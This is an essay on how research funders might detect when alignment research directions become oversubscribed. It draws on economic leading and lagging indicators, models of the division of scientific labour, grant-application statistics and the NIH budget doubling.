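# Leading and lagging indicators of oversubscription in alignment research

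## What leading and lagging indicators are, and the steps from a grant call to a citation

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Its research directions are lines of work with shared questions and methods. Interpretability, for example, studies what happens inside a trained model, while scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. A funder who thinks a direction deserves more attention can offer money for it, and researchers may follow. If too many do, the direction becomes oversubscribed, meaning that one more researcher would add more value in another direction. The funder might detect this from several measurements, ranging from grant applications to citations, but these become available at very different times. Economists faced a similar problem with recessions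 in the 1930s, and their distinction between leading, coincident and lagging indicators is useful here too.

### Who pays for alignment research, and how people enter it

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for their own alignment teams. Outside the companies, much of the money comes from philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in the same year. Governments also contribute. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million with companies and foundations. A single research group often draws on several of these sources.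 *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's principal supporters. Most such figures cover "AI safety", which includes misuse and security as well as alignment.

Some newcomers enter the field with a grant. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Others come through mentorship programs. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, planned its summer 2026 program for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows join streams, each with limited places and one or more mentors who share an agenda. They work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, some stay for another 6 to 12 months, and a number later take jobs at laboratories. Laboratories also hire people directly, and universities bring in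 doctoral students and faculty. A count of applications to one foundation therefore won't include a physicist whom a laboratory recruits, even though that physicist adds as much to the crowding of a research direction as a grantee does.

### Where the distinction comes from

In 1937 a steep recession interrupted the American recovery from the Great Depression. The economist Geoffrey Moore recounts in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (1979) that Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, which statistics would best indicate the recession's end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up a list in six weeks. The published version, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (Mitchell and Burns, 1938), examined 487 monthly or quarterly series and selected 71 whose timing had been fairly consistent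 in past recoveries.

Mitchell and Burns judged whether a series was early or late by comparing it with a "reference date", the month around which the upturns in production, employment, prices and many other activities clustered. They subtracted the reference date from the date of each series' own turn. If the reference date of a recovery is June, a series that turned up in March has a timing of −3 months, which is a lead, and a series that turned up in August has a timing of +2 months, which is a lag.

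The three groups took their familiar form twelve years later, when Moore (1950), in *A Tentative List of Current Indicators*, classified 21 series as leading, roughly coincident or lagging. The average working week in manufacturing was a leading indicator, because employers can change hours before they hire or dismiss anyone. Employment outside agriculture was roughly coincident, and bank interest rates on business loans were lagging. Moore cautioned that the average timings ran continuously from long leads to long lags, so the borders between the groups are partly a matter of convenience.

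The grouping held up reasonably well on later data. Moore tested the 1950 list on the business cycles of 1948 to 1975 and found that 75 percent of the timings fell in the expected class, compared with 77 percent before 1938. The length of the lead was much less stable. On average, the leading group turned 12 months before a peak in the economy but only about 2 months before a trough. Leading indicators also sometimes turned when no recession or recovery followed.

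Mitchell and Burns wanted an ideal indicator to cover half a century or longer, so that they could observe it under many conditions, but they found no series that met all their criteria. Research funders have far less history to learn from, and alignment research has no comparable run of repeated episodes. A claim that some measure leads oversubscription therefore has to rest mostly on how that measure works, with one or two cases as a check. Mitchell and Burns also thought it unsafe to judge current conditions by any single series, and doing so is riskier when the record is this short.

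### Why the reference event has to come first

The same statistic can lead one event and lag another. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives the unemployment rate as an example. The rate rose from 4.4 percent in May 2007 to 5.0 percent by December 2007, when the economy peaked, so its rise led the recession. After the trough of March 1991, unemployment kept rising for 15 months, so its fall lagged the recovery.

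Bond yields both lead and lag an economic recovery. A fall in yields makes borrowing cheaper and helps a recovery begin. Once the recovery is under way, demand for loans pushes yields back up. Moore (1978), in *When Lagging Indicators Lead*, pointed out that the fall is a leading indicator of recovery and the rise is a lagging one. Citation counts may also both lead and lag. They lag the funding push that paid for the papers, but they lead the next grant call if a funder consults them while planning it.

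The reference event for oversubscription is the moment a research direction becomes oversubscribed, but nobody publishes that date. Alignment research has no agreed measure of oversubscription and no committee to date it. Even for recessions, which have monthly figures on income, spending and employment, the NBER's dating committee has announced turning points 4 to 21 months after they happened, because it waits until it has no doubt that a turn took place.

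This leaves some uncertainty in every label. For example, a funder might announce a call in January, receive applications in February, and make awards in June that bring thirty people into a direction. If those thirty people cause the oversubscription, the February applications lead it by four months and the preprints of the following spring lag it. If the direction already had too many researchers in January, the applications also lag, by a month. An indicator from early in the funding process is a leading indicator only if the oversubscription comes later.

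### The steps from call to citation

A funding push is a deliberate, dated effort to draw researchers into particular directions. It usually starts with a call for proposals, and the steps that follow produce a series of counts, each of a different group of people.

| Step | Indicator | People in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Call announced | Money and directions on offer | Nobody yet |
| Applications | Grant applications; requests for places with mentors | People who want to enter or stay |
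| Awards | Number of awards; success rate | People whom a funder or mentor chose |
| Research | Grantees, fellows and staff at work | People in the direction, so far as employers and programs list them |
| Preprint | Preprint volume | Teams with a finished manuscript, whoever paid for it |
| Peer review | Submissions to conferences and journals | Teams that want formal acceptance |
| Publication | Accepted papers | Teams whose papers got through review |
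| Citation | Citations to those papers | Authors of later work |

A call from 2025 illustrates the first steps. Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety, including interpretability benchmarks and toy models for interpretability, and planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which it encouraged people to send even if they were unsure their project fitted. It described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand for funding there was, so the number of applications was itself useful information.

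A 300-word form is easy to submit, so a count of applications includes both people with a settled plan and people with a passing idea. MATS, a mentorship program, lets applicants who reach its second stage apply to any number of streams within the tracks that advanced them, so there can be several times as many stream applications as applicants. Application counts also omit researchers whom funders approach directly, which is how Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants, according to Manifund. Excess demand means that applicants outnumber places or grants, and it can exist without oversubscription.

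Awards go to only a small share of applicants. In one 2026 round, the new funding platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and funded 33 projects, a success rate of just under 6 percent. With a fixed budget, the platform might have funded about 33 projects whether 200 people applied or 2,000. The number of awards thus depends mainly on the money available, while the success rate also changes with the number of applicants. Outsiders may have to wait for either figure. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, closed a call for interpretability research on 26 May 2026 and had named no recipients by 1 November. Its staff could have counted the applications in May, but more than five months later outsiders still could not count the awards.

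The research itself is the hardest step to observe. Open Philanthropy expected its projects to last between 6 and 24 months, and a grantee may publish nothing in that time. Programs and employers publish some names, but nobody keeps a complete list of who works on which research direction.

Preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without peer review, are usually the first research output that anyone can count. Counting them also captures people whom the earlier indicators miss, such as laboratory employees who never applied for a grant. However, readers can't tell from a preprint which funding push, if any, drew its authors into the research direction. Some grantees never appear in the count because their projects fail or they choose not to write them up.

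Peer review then sorts the papers. Some conferences, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, make their submissions public, so an observer can count papers while they are still under review. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used ICLR's public ratings to study how well reviewers tell papers apart. ICLR accepted about three in ten reviewed papers in 2024 and 2025, and authors withdrew a quarter of the reviewed papers in 2025. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the 2027 conference a second time with new reviewers, only 47 percent of the accepted papers were accepted again. The number of accepted papers therefore depends a good deal on luck. This luck should mostly average out in a research direction with a thousand submissions, but in one with thirty it could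 be mistaken for a trend.

Citations come last, and they come from yet another group of people, those who cite the earlier papers in later ones. A direction can therefore keep gaining citations for years after newcomers have stopped entering it. The steps don't always happen in this order. Researchers can cite a preprint before any journal accepts it, and many papers skip one or more steps. The delay depends heavily on how long each step takes, which varies widely between funders and kinds of project.

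### Counts and shares

All of these indicators tend to rise when the whole field grows, even in directions that have not become more popular relative to the others. Suppose alignment researchers post 400 preprints in one year, 100 of them on interpretability, and two years later they post 1,000, 200 of them on interpretability. The interpretability count has doubled, but its share has fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Someone who looked only at the count might conclude that newcomers were crowding into interpretability, when most of the growth had gone to other directions.

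Arbuzov and colleagues report that the number of papers under review at ICLR rose from 18,791 for the 2026 conference to 40,458 for 2027, an increase of 115 percent. If submissions in one research direction had doubled over the same period, its share of the total would have fallen by about 7 percent. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The count grew 38-fold, but because the conferences also grew, safety's share of accepted papers grew about 13-fold, from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. These counts use a fairly narrow definition of safety that excludes general work on reliability.

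The choice of comparison group can reverse the answer. If all of machine learning produced 10,000 preprints in the first year of the invented example and 16,000 in the last, interpretability's share of machine learning rose from 1 to 1.25 percent while its share of alignment research fell. A funder choosing between alignment directions needs the share of alignment research, while one who wants to know whether alignment work is drawing people from the rest of machine learning needs the share of machine learning.

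A falling share does not prove that a direction has room, however. If interpretability had only enough good problems for 150 papers a year, 200 would be too many regardless of how many papers other directions produced. The share indicates whether newcomers favour a direction over its neighbours, while the count better approximates how many people are competing for the same problems. Neither measures the value of one more researcher, so a funder would want to see both.

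A late indicator has a long warning delay, which is the time from the start of a funding push to when the indicator could have justified a warning. During that time, funders keep spending money and people keep committing years of their careers. A funder therefore needs to know which indicators come early enough to act on, and how much time would be lost by waiting for the others.

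## What it means for a research direction to be oversubscribed

An indicator leads or lags a particular event, so the event needs an exact definition. Oversubscription depends on marginal value, the extra value that one more researcher would produce. Marginal value usually falls as more researchers join a direction, because the first ones take the most promising problems and later ones work on what remains or duplicate others' work.

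### The definition

Let V_i(n) be the value that n researchers produce in direction i, and V_i'(n) the marginal value of one more. Direction i is oversubscribed relative to direction j when

V_i'(n_i) < V_j'(n_j)

where n_i and n_j are the numbers of researchers now working in each.

Suppose that direction A has 40 researchers who produce 320 units of value, and direction B has 10 who produce 60. If one researcher moved from A to B, A's output would fall by 2 units to 318 and B's would rise by 5 to 65, so the total would rise from 380 to 383. A is therefore oversubscribed relative to B, even though A produces more per researcher (8 units against 6) and its 40th researcher does useful work.

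In extreme cases, adding another researcher does harm. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990), a philosophical study of how scientists should divide themselves between methods, mentions research on sensitive animals, whose behaviour would change if too many people observed them. A direction becomes oversubscribed long before additional researchers do harm.

Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy. Marginal values are almost never exactly equal, so every direction except the one with the highest marginal value would be oversubscribed relative to something. A funder should therefore look for a gap that is larger than both the error in its own estimates and the value lost by moving people. A researcher with five years' experience in interpretability might need a year to become equally useful elsewhere, and that year counts against the move. Newcomers have less experience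 to give up, so a smaller gap can justify steering them elsewhere.

Comparing one researcher at a time can also mislead. Some methods produce little until they have a critical mass of people, and Kitcher described their chance of success with an S-shaped curve. If a method would have a 30 percent chance of success with 20 people, the first person on Kitcher's curve adds only about 0.2 percentage points, but a group of ten brings the chance to 15 percent, an average of 1.5 points per person. A funder deciding whether to start a new direction should therefore ask what a whole group would add.

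### Excess demand, popularity and failure

A neglected direction might have one mentor and fifty applicants. If the mentor can take only three, demand for places far exceeds supply, yet only four people will be working in the direction. A second mentor might add more there than almost anywhere else, while another applicant who started work without a mentor might add almost nothing. The marginal value of another researcher therefore depends on whether the funder is considering a senior person or an unsupervised junior.

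Asking the mentor to take more trainees would only partly solve the problem. MATS surveyed the mentors in its winter 2023–24 program and found that for 95 percent of them, an additional trainee would have taken time from their own projects. The fifty applications are better read as a reason to pay for a second mentor, if a suitable person exists.

A direction's popularity is the number of people who work in it or want to. A direction with 200 researchers can be less crowded than one with 20 if its results keep opening new questions. If someone invents a technique for studying models that were previously out of reach, the 201st researcher may find a problem as good as the 50th did, because the technique has raised the whole curve V_i(n). A count of researchers would not show this. Whether interpretability is such a direction is disputed.

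A direction has failed when its basic idea doesn't work, so that even the first few researchers produce little. Its marginal value is low, so it counts as oversubscribed under the formula. If half the researchers leave a crowded direction, those who stay can return to the better problems and the marginal value recovers, so a funder would limit entry. A funder would close a failed direction, because it wouldn't improve even if half its researchers left.

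A research direction can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to succeed. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving continents would take impossibly large forces, and most geologists gave up on continental drift. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing it. Kitcher argues that the community was better off with this small minority than with nobody working on the theory, even if the evidence at the time favoured the other side. But a direction that could usefully absorb five people may still be oversubscribed with fifty.

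### Why credit attracts too many people to one direction

Researchers choose directions partly for their own benefit, and several economic and philosophical models examine whether such choices distribute them sensibly. In Kitcher's model, a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule can use either of two methods, of which method I has the better prospects. Each method's chance of success rises towards a ceiling as more people use it. If every chemist picks the better method, nobody is working on method II if method I fails.

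Kitcher then supposes that the discoverer wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. A chemist's chance of winning is now the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, or p(n)/n. Some chemists will leave the crowded method because they would have fewer rivals on the other. The table applies this to an invented case of 100 chemists. It uses one of Kitcher's equations, p(n) = p(1 − e^(−0.05n)), with a ceiling p of 60 percent for method I and 30 percent for method II.

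| How the chemists choose | Method I | Method II | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the method with better prospects | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Everyone maximises their own chance of the prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| A planner maximises the community's chance | 57 | 43 | 83% |

Kitcher's main point was that the prize brings chemists most of the way to the division a planner would choose. Self-interest still leaves method I with 15 people too many. At 72 to 28, moving one chemist to method II would gain the community more than four times what it lost, but no chemist wants to move because each considers the average p(n)/n, whereas the community's gain depends on the marginal value. Larger communities can do much worse when methods need a critical mass, because nobody benefits from being the first to leave. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, since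 their students move with them.

The model assumes that the chemists are equally talented, know the probabilities and cannot succeed with both methods. Kitcher acknowledged that these were idealisations. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised the model. In their alternative, described on Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, research approaches are points on a landscape, and scientists learn their payoffs only by exploring. That seems closer to the position of a newcomer to alignment, who can see where other people are working but not how much is left to find there.

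In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) studied how researchers choose among projects that differ in importance and difficulty. They found that if credit for a project is proportional to its importance and split equally among those who succeed, researchers' choices will generally not be the best for the community. For example, suppose two researchers can each work on project A, worth 10, or project B, worth 6, and each has a 50 percent chance of success at either. If both choose A, at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time, so the expected total is 7.5 and each expects credit of 3.75. A researcher who switched to B would expect only 3, so neither switches, even though the expected total would be 8 with one on each project. The second researcher on A adds only 2.5 to the expected total but expects 3.75 in credit, 1.25 of which the first would have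 earned if working on A alone.

Kleinberg and Oren also showed that a community can correct this by giving some projects more credit than their importance deserves. In the example, treating B as though it were worth 8 would raise the expected credit for working on it to 4, which is enough to attract one of the researchers. A funder could try something similar by offering larger grants or prizes for work in a direction with few researchers.

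Both models assume that researchers will work on one of the available projects. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) also lets scientists stay out of the race and continue their ordinary work. Solution times are random, and adding scientists shortens the expected time. If one scientist would need 90 months on average, nine equally able scientists would need 10 months and ten would need 9. The tenth scientist has a one in ten chance of winning the prize but brings the expected solution forward by only a month. As the number of scientists, n, grows, each one's chance of winning falls roughly as 1/n, while the time saved by the last entrant falls roughly as 1/n², so credit can keep attracting people after their contribution has become small.

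However, Bergstrom and colleagues found that too few scientists may work on a problem if society values the solution much more than the profession rewards it. Alignment could have too few researchers overall and still have too many in one direction.

### When duplication is useful

Scientific credit goes mainly to whoever is first, a convention known as the priority rule. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended it as a way of allocating effort among research programs for the benefit of society. The rule gives little reward for a second success, which is suitable when a second success adds little to the first. But a second team that repeats an experiment may show that the first result was wrong. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objected that Kitcher's and Strevens's arguments rely on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and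 that the priority rule discourages scientists from checking.

Suppose ten teams run the same alignment experiment to test a hypothesis that has a 50 percent chance of being true. Each experiment gives a positive result 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability to 80 percent, a second to 94 percent and a third to over 98 percent. The other seven together can add less than two percentage points. It therefore makes sense for two or three teams to run the experiment, but most of the ten would probably contribute more elsewhere.

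This calculation assumes that the teams make independent errors. If all ten use the same code on the same model, a bug could mislead all of them, and one team with different tools would be worth more than several with the same ones. Racing may also make the work worse. The economists Hill and Stein found that structural biologists did poorer-quality work on projects with more competition. A crowded direction could therefore need more replication than a less crowded one, though a funder would do better to commission that replication than to hope that rival teams provide it by accident.

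### Careers, tools and mentors

A popular direction attracts researchers partly because it offers credit and partly because it is a relatively safe way to build a career. At the end of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, more than 60 percent of trainees still saw their publication record as an obstacle. An established direction gives such researchers recognised questions and reviewers who already know why those questions matter.

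Researchers who lose a race to publish can still do fairly well. Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 races to publish protein structures, and Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that the papers that came second were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published. They also received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, but this penalty is much smaller than in Kitcher's model, where the winner takes the whole prize. If alignment works similarly, the twentieth team on a question can still expect to publish a paper, whether or not it is useful to the field.

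Shared tools make it easier to start working on a problem. In Bergstrom and colleagues' model of a research race, every scientist who enters has a fixed cost for learning techniques and equipping a laboratory, and this cost falls once methods become standard. Among equally able scientists, halving the cost doubles the number who find it worth entering. The number of entrants that would be best for society also rises, but only by about 40 percent in a large race, even if the cost to society halves too. Public code and tutorials are valuable in themselves, but they can draw people away from problems that still need good tools to problems that already have them.

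Newcomers' choice of research direction also depends on which mentors are available. Viola (2015) argued in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that the distribution of researchers depends on institutions as well as on individual choices that balance each other out. MATS, one such institution, had about 60 trainees in winter 2023–24, in a field it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers. It worried that choosing too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally change the field's composition.

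MATS reasoned that the value of adding a mentor depends on which mentors it has already chosen, because some research agendas overlap and others complement each other. A fifth mentor on a topic may add less than the first, while a mentor who can test other groups' methods may add more when those groups are in the program. MATS applied similar reasoning to trainees: one place with a new mentor could be worth more than an eighth place with an experienced one. It couldn't calculate all these interactions, so it relied on simpler questions, such as what trusted experts thought of an agenda and what the mentor would do without the program.

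The value of work in one direction can depend on how many people work in others, but in the formula V_i depends only on the number of people in direction i. For example, a new method for detecting deception in models is worth more if other researchers are ready to try it on realistic cases. A more accurate formula would use the total value V(n_1, n_2, ...) of all directions, and compare how much it rises when one person joins direction i with how much it rises when that person joins direction j instead.

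### Is alignment research too small to be crowded?

One objection is that no direction can have too many people when the whole field has so few. A tally of organisations in September 2025 found about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, roughly double an estimate of 300 from 2022. If the field kept growing at the tally's rate of 21 percent a year, it would have nearly 800 by the end of 2026. The 2027 ICLR conference alone had about fifty times that many papers under review.

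The tally is rough. It lists Apart Research twice and omits researchers at universities and companies that don't describe their work as AI safety. Its total also includes security and evaluations, so the number working on alignment depends on how alignment is defined. Some researchers count a few hundred people in direct alignment work, while others count only work on aligning superintelligent systems and conclude that almost nobody is doing it.

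Oversubscription is relative, so even a small field can distribute its people badly. In the tally, organisations labelled as interpretability have 122 full-time equivalents, compared with 11 for those labelled as AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned. Suppose the next person to join control could take an important problem that nobody has worked on, while the next to join interpretability would be the fourth person on a minor one. Interpretability would then be oversubscribed relative to control, even though both are tiny by the standards of machine learning.

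The headcounts don't establish this. The tally gives each organisation a single label, so it puts all 40 people it lists at Anthropic under interpretability and all 30 at Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research. Interpretability may also have ten times as many good problems as control.

The objection is stronger when alignment is compared with work outside the field. If even the most crowded alignment direction has a higher marginal value than improving online advertisements, it makes sense to keep recruiting from the advertising industry. A funder who finds one direction oversubscribed relative to another has a reason to steer the next recruit to the other direction, but no reason to want a smaller field.

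### Why every indicator is a proxy

Funders cannot observe marginal value directly, because nobody can see what a direction would have produced with one researcher fewer, and the value of a result may be unclear for years. The available indicators are only counts of people or their output. Even a perfect measure of output per researcher would give the average, which was 8 units in direction A when the last person added only 2.

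A funder can estimate marginal value somewhat better by comparing the weakest proposal it funded in one direction with the best it rejected in another. If reviewers consistently prefer the rejected proposal, the money would probably do more good in the second direction. But this is still a forecast by reviewers, who may share the field's enthusiasms, and it covers only people who applied. Any indicator therefore needs a separate argument connecting it to marginal value, and how early the indicator appears doesn't affect whether that argument is sound.

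## Grant application counts

A rise in grant applications can come months before a rise in the number of researchers, because most applicants for new projects have not started the work yet. The funder knows the total when the call closes, or week by week if it accepts applications all year. Outsiders have to wait until the funder publishes the total, and some funders never do. The total also depends on how the funder designs the call, so it can change a lot even when the number of interested people stays the same.

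### What goes into a count

An application count A is the product of four quantities:

A = N × b × e × r

N is the number of people who want money for this general kind of work, b is the share of them whose plans fit the call, e is the share of those who finish an application, and r is the average number of applications each of them submits. A funder who wants to know whether newcomers are entering a direction is interested in N, but the design of the call affects b, e and r.

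The breadth of a call, b, affects the number of applications in each direction as well as the total. Of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), seven came under "model transparency", which is largely interpretability. If applicants had picked areas at random, a third of them would have chosen one of those seven. Open Philanthropy also starred eight areas as favourites, marked three as having a high bar, and encouraged applicants with several interests to avoid those three. The number of applications in each area would therefore have depended on Open Philanthropy's preferences as well as the applicants'.

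The effort needed to apply affects e. Suppose a funder replaces a ten-page proposal with a 300-word form and changes nothing else. Suppose also that 150 people would spend a week on the proposal, and another 300 would spend an hour on the form but not a week on the proposal.

| | Ten-page proposal | 300-word form |
|---|---|---|
| People interested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People whose plans fit the call | 600 | 600 |
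| People who finish an application | 150 | 450 |
| Applications per applicant | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total applications | 180 | 540 |
| Success rate with 30 grants | 17% | 6% |

If a funder replaces its ten-page application with a shorter form and applications rise from 180 one year to 540 the next, the success rate falls by two thirds, although nobody has become more interested in the field. The shorter form may still be a good idea, since some of the extra applicants could be excellent researchers who were too busy to write ten pages. But the funder can't compare the two years' counts. Counting only full proposals wouldn't solve this if the funder invites people to write them, because the funder then decides how many there are.

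Repeat and parallel applications raise r. Open Philanthropy welcomed several expressions of interest from the same person, and OpenAI let people join more than one application to its 2023 call. Researchers may also send one project to several funders, so the funders' combined total counts that project more than once. Rejected applicants add to the count when they reapply. Someone who reapplies until a funder accepts, with the same chance each time, needs an average of 3.3 attempts at a success rate of 30 percent and 5 attempts at 20 percent. A funding cut that lowers the success rate can therefore increase the number of applications even if the number of applicants stays the same.

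### What alignment funders have published

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026. In later years, most of the grants were for work on risks from AI. Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in 2021, recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that in 2020 it ran three rounds a year with about 50 applications each. The fund's grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the average number of applications per month for the next few years. The following report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), gives a total of 825 applications over 11 months.

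| Period | Applications a month | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 12 | Three rounds a year |
| July to December 2021 | 35 | Applications open all year |
| 2022 | 69 | Funding bar rose at the end of the year |
| Early 2023 | 90 | Higher bar |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 75 | Bar peaked around September 2023 |

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund grew roughly sevenfold between 2020 and early 2023, but the fund's figures don't separate the possible causes. In 2021, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime* announced that applicants would no longer have to wait for a round. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended grants from the Future Fund that its founder had financed, and some people who would have applied there probably turned to the Long-Term Future Fund. ChatGPT came out the same month and drew attention to AI risk. The figures also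 include applications for work outside alignment, since the fund's grants in this period included some to a prediction-market company and to meetups for a blog's readers.

The apparent fall from 90 to 75 applications a month may come from a difference in counting. For January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues reported 327 paid grants and an acceptance rate of 37.4 percent, which imply about 55 to 60 applications a month, but their monthly averages imply about 74. The acceptance rate seems to leave out some applications, perhaps those that applicants withdrew. If the later total of 825 leaves out the same kind, applications rose from about 55–60 a month to 75. The fund went back to rounds in early 2025, as it explained in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, so monthly counts from then on would have been hard to compare with these.

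Applications to the UK's Alignment Project are a better measure of interest in alignment itself. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5 percent. Demand clearly exceeded the available funding, but this does not necessarily mean that alignment research was oversubscribed, because the project set out to attract people from fields such as economics and cognitive science, and many applicants may not have been working on alignment.

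Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was partly an experiment to measure demand, and it invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the topics. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, does not appear to have published the number of applications or a split by research area.

OpenAI ran a similar call, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, with $10 million for directions that included interpretability and scalable oversight. OpenAI required no previous alignment experience and promised a simple application. Jan Leike, who then co-led its superalignment team, said in 2024 that the company had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications, or just under 2 percent. He broke down the awards by research area but did not do the same for the applications. Schmidt Sciences announced 27 projects in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) but did not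 give the number of applicants.

Even if both counts were exact, the drop from 2,700 applications in OpenAI's call to 800 in the Alignment Project's would mostly reflect differences between the calls rather than a fall in interest. OpenAI offered grants of up to $2 million and fellowships for graduate students, while the Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers from many disciplines.

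### Why a success rate falls

If a funder spends M on grants of average size g and receives A applications, the success rate is

s = M / (g × A)

The rate falls if applications increase, the money shrinks, or the average grant grows. It also falls if the funder raises its bar and leaves money unspent or moves it elsewhere. A funder often raises its bar because it has less money or more applicants, so these explanations overlap.

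Tracking applications, grants and spending separately shows why a funder's acceptance rate has fallen. If applications rise while the number of grants stays level, the cause is more applications. If applications stay level while spending and the number of grants fall, the funder either has less money or has become stricter, and its remaining budget should show which. A funder can measure the effect of a higher bar by applying it to projects it has already scored.

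The Long-Term Future Fund's success rate fell from 37.4 percent in the period to April 2023 to 19.3 percent in the following 11 months. The average paid grant was about $37,000 in the first period and $38,000 in the second, so larger grants weren't the reason. The number of paid grants fell from about 20 a month to 13, which accounts for much of the drop. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the bar they adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year. That change alone would lower a 37 percent success rate to about 27 percent, and the fund raised its bar several more times during 2023. Zhang and colleagues attributed these increases to a shortage of money. The drop in the success rate is therefore weak evidence that too many people were entering the field.

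Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that the number of grants at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, halved over seven years while applications grew by more than 80 percent. If the success rate had started at 36 percent, the fall in grants alone would have reduced it to 18 percent, the rise in applications alone to 20 percent, and both together to 10 percent. An observer who saw only the final rate could easily attribute the whole drop to competition among researchers.

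More money can hide a rise in applications in the same way. The Alignment Project started with £15 million and had £27 million by the time it announced its grants. With the same applicants and average grant size, the original sum would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60, and the success rate would have been about 4 percent.

A funder can also raise its bar for a single research direction. Zhang and colleagues announced that the Long-Term Future Fund would be stricter with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside a model, because they thought other funders and employers were giving it more attention. This would lower the direction's success rate even if applications stayed the same. An outsider who cited the lower rate as evidence of crowding would be counting the fund managers' opinion twice.

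### The doubling of the NIH budget

Alignment funders have only a few years of figures, but American biomedical research has a longer record. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from under $14 billion to about $27 billion. Applications for its research project grants rose from about 24,000 to 35,000 a year. The success rate stayed close to 30 percent because the number of grants grew almost as fast.

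NIH's budget stopped growing after 2003, but applications kept increasing. In 2006 NIH received about 46,000 applications, and its success rate had fallen to about 20 percent. The number of grants had also declined, from roughly 10,400 to 9,100. If it had stayed at 10,400, the success rate would still have dropped to about 23 percent, so most of the fall came from the additional applications.

The demographer Michael Teitelbaum explained in *Structural Disequilibria in Biomedical Research* (2008) why demand for grants kept growing. Grants pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who later apply for grants of their own. Universities had also built new laboratories and hired scientists whom they expected to bring in NIH money. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen argued that the sudden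 increase and equally sudden stop had been especially hard on young researchers, and that a gradual increase would have been better.

A funder who watched only the success rate would have had little reason to worry before 2004. The application count was an earlier sign, rising more than 40 percent during the doubling. That rise alone would not have justified a warning, because funding was growing even faster. The funder would have needed to compare the expected number of future applicants with the money likely to be available once the doubling ended. This suggests that a stable success rate during a funding push in alignment isn't very reassuring.

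The NIH precedent is limited because the totals cover all of biomedical research and can't show whether cancer biology, say, had too many people compared with neuroscience. Some of the later applications also came from people NIH had already rejected, who had more reason to reapply as their chances fell.

### Applications written with AI

An AI tool that drafts proposals reduces the work of applying, much as a shorter form does, and can make it practical for one person to submit many. *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (NIH, 2025) gave evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It expected the limit to affect relatively few people, since not many had been averaging more than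 six.

The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 17 percent between 2022 and 2024, and by 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, which means they grew by about a third in 2025 alone. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, the institute's director, James Wilsdon, said that early data for 2026 suggested even faster growth.

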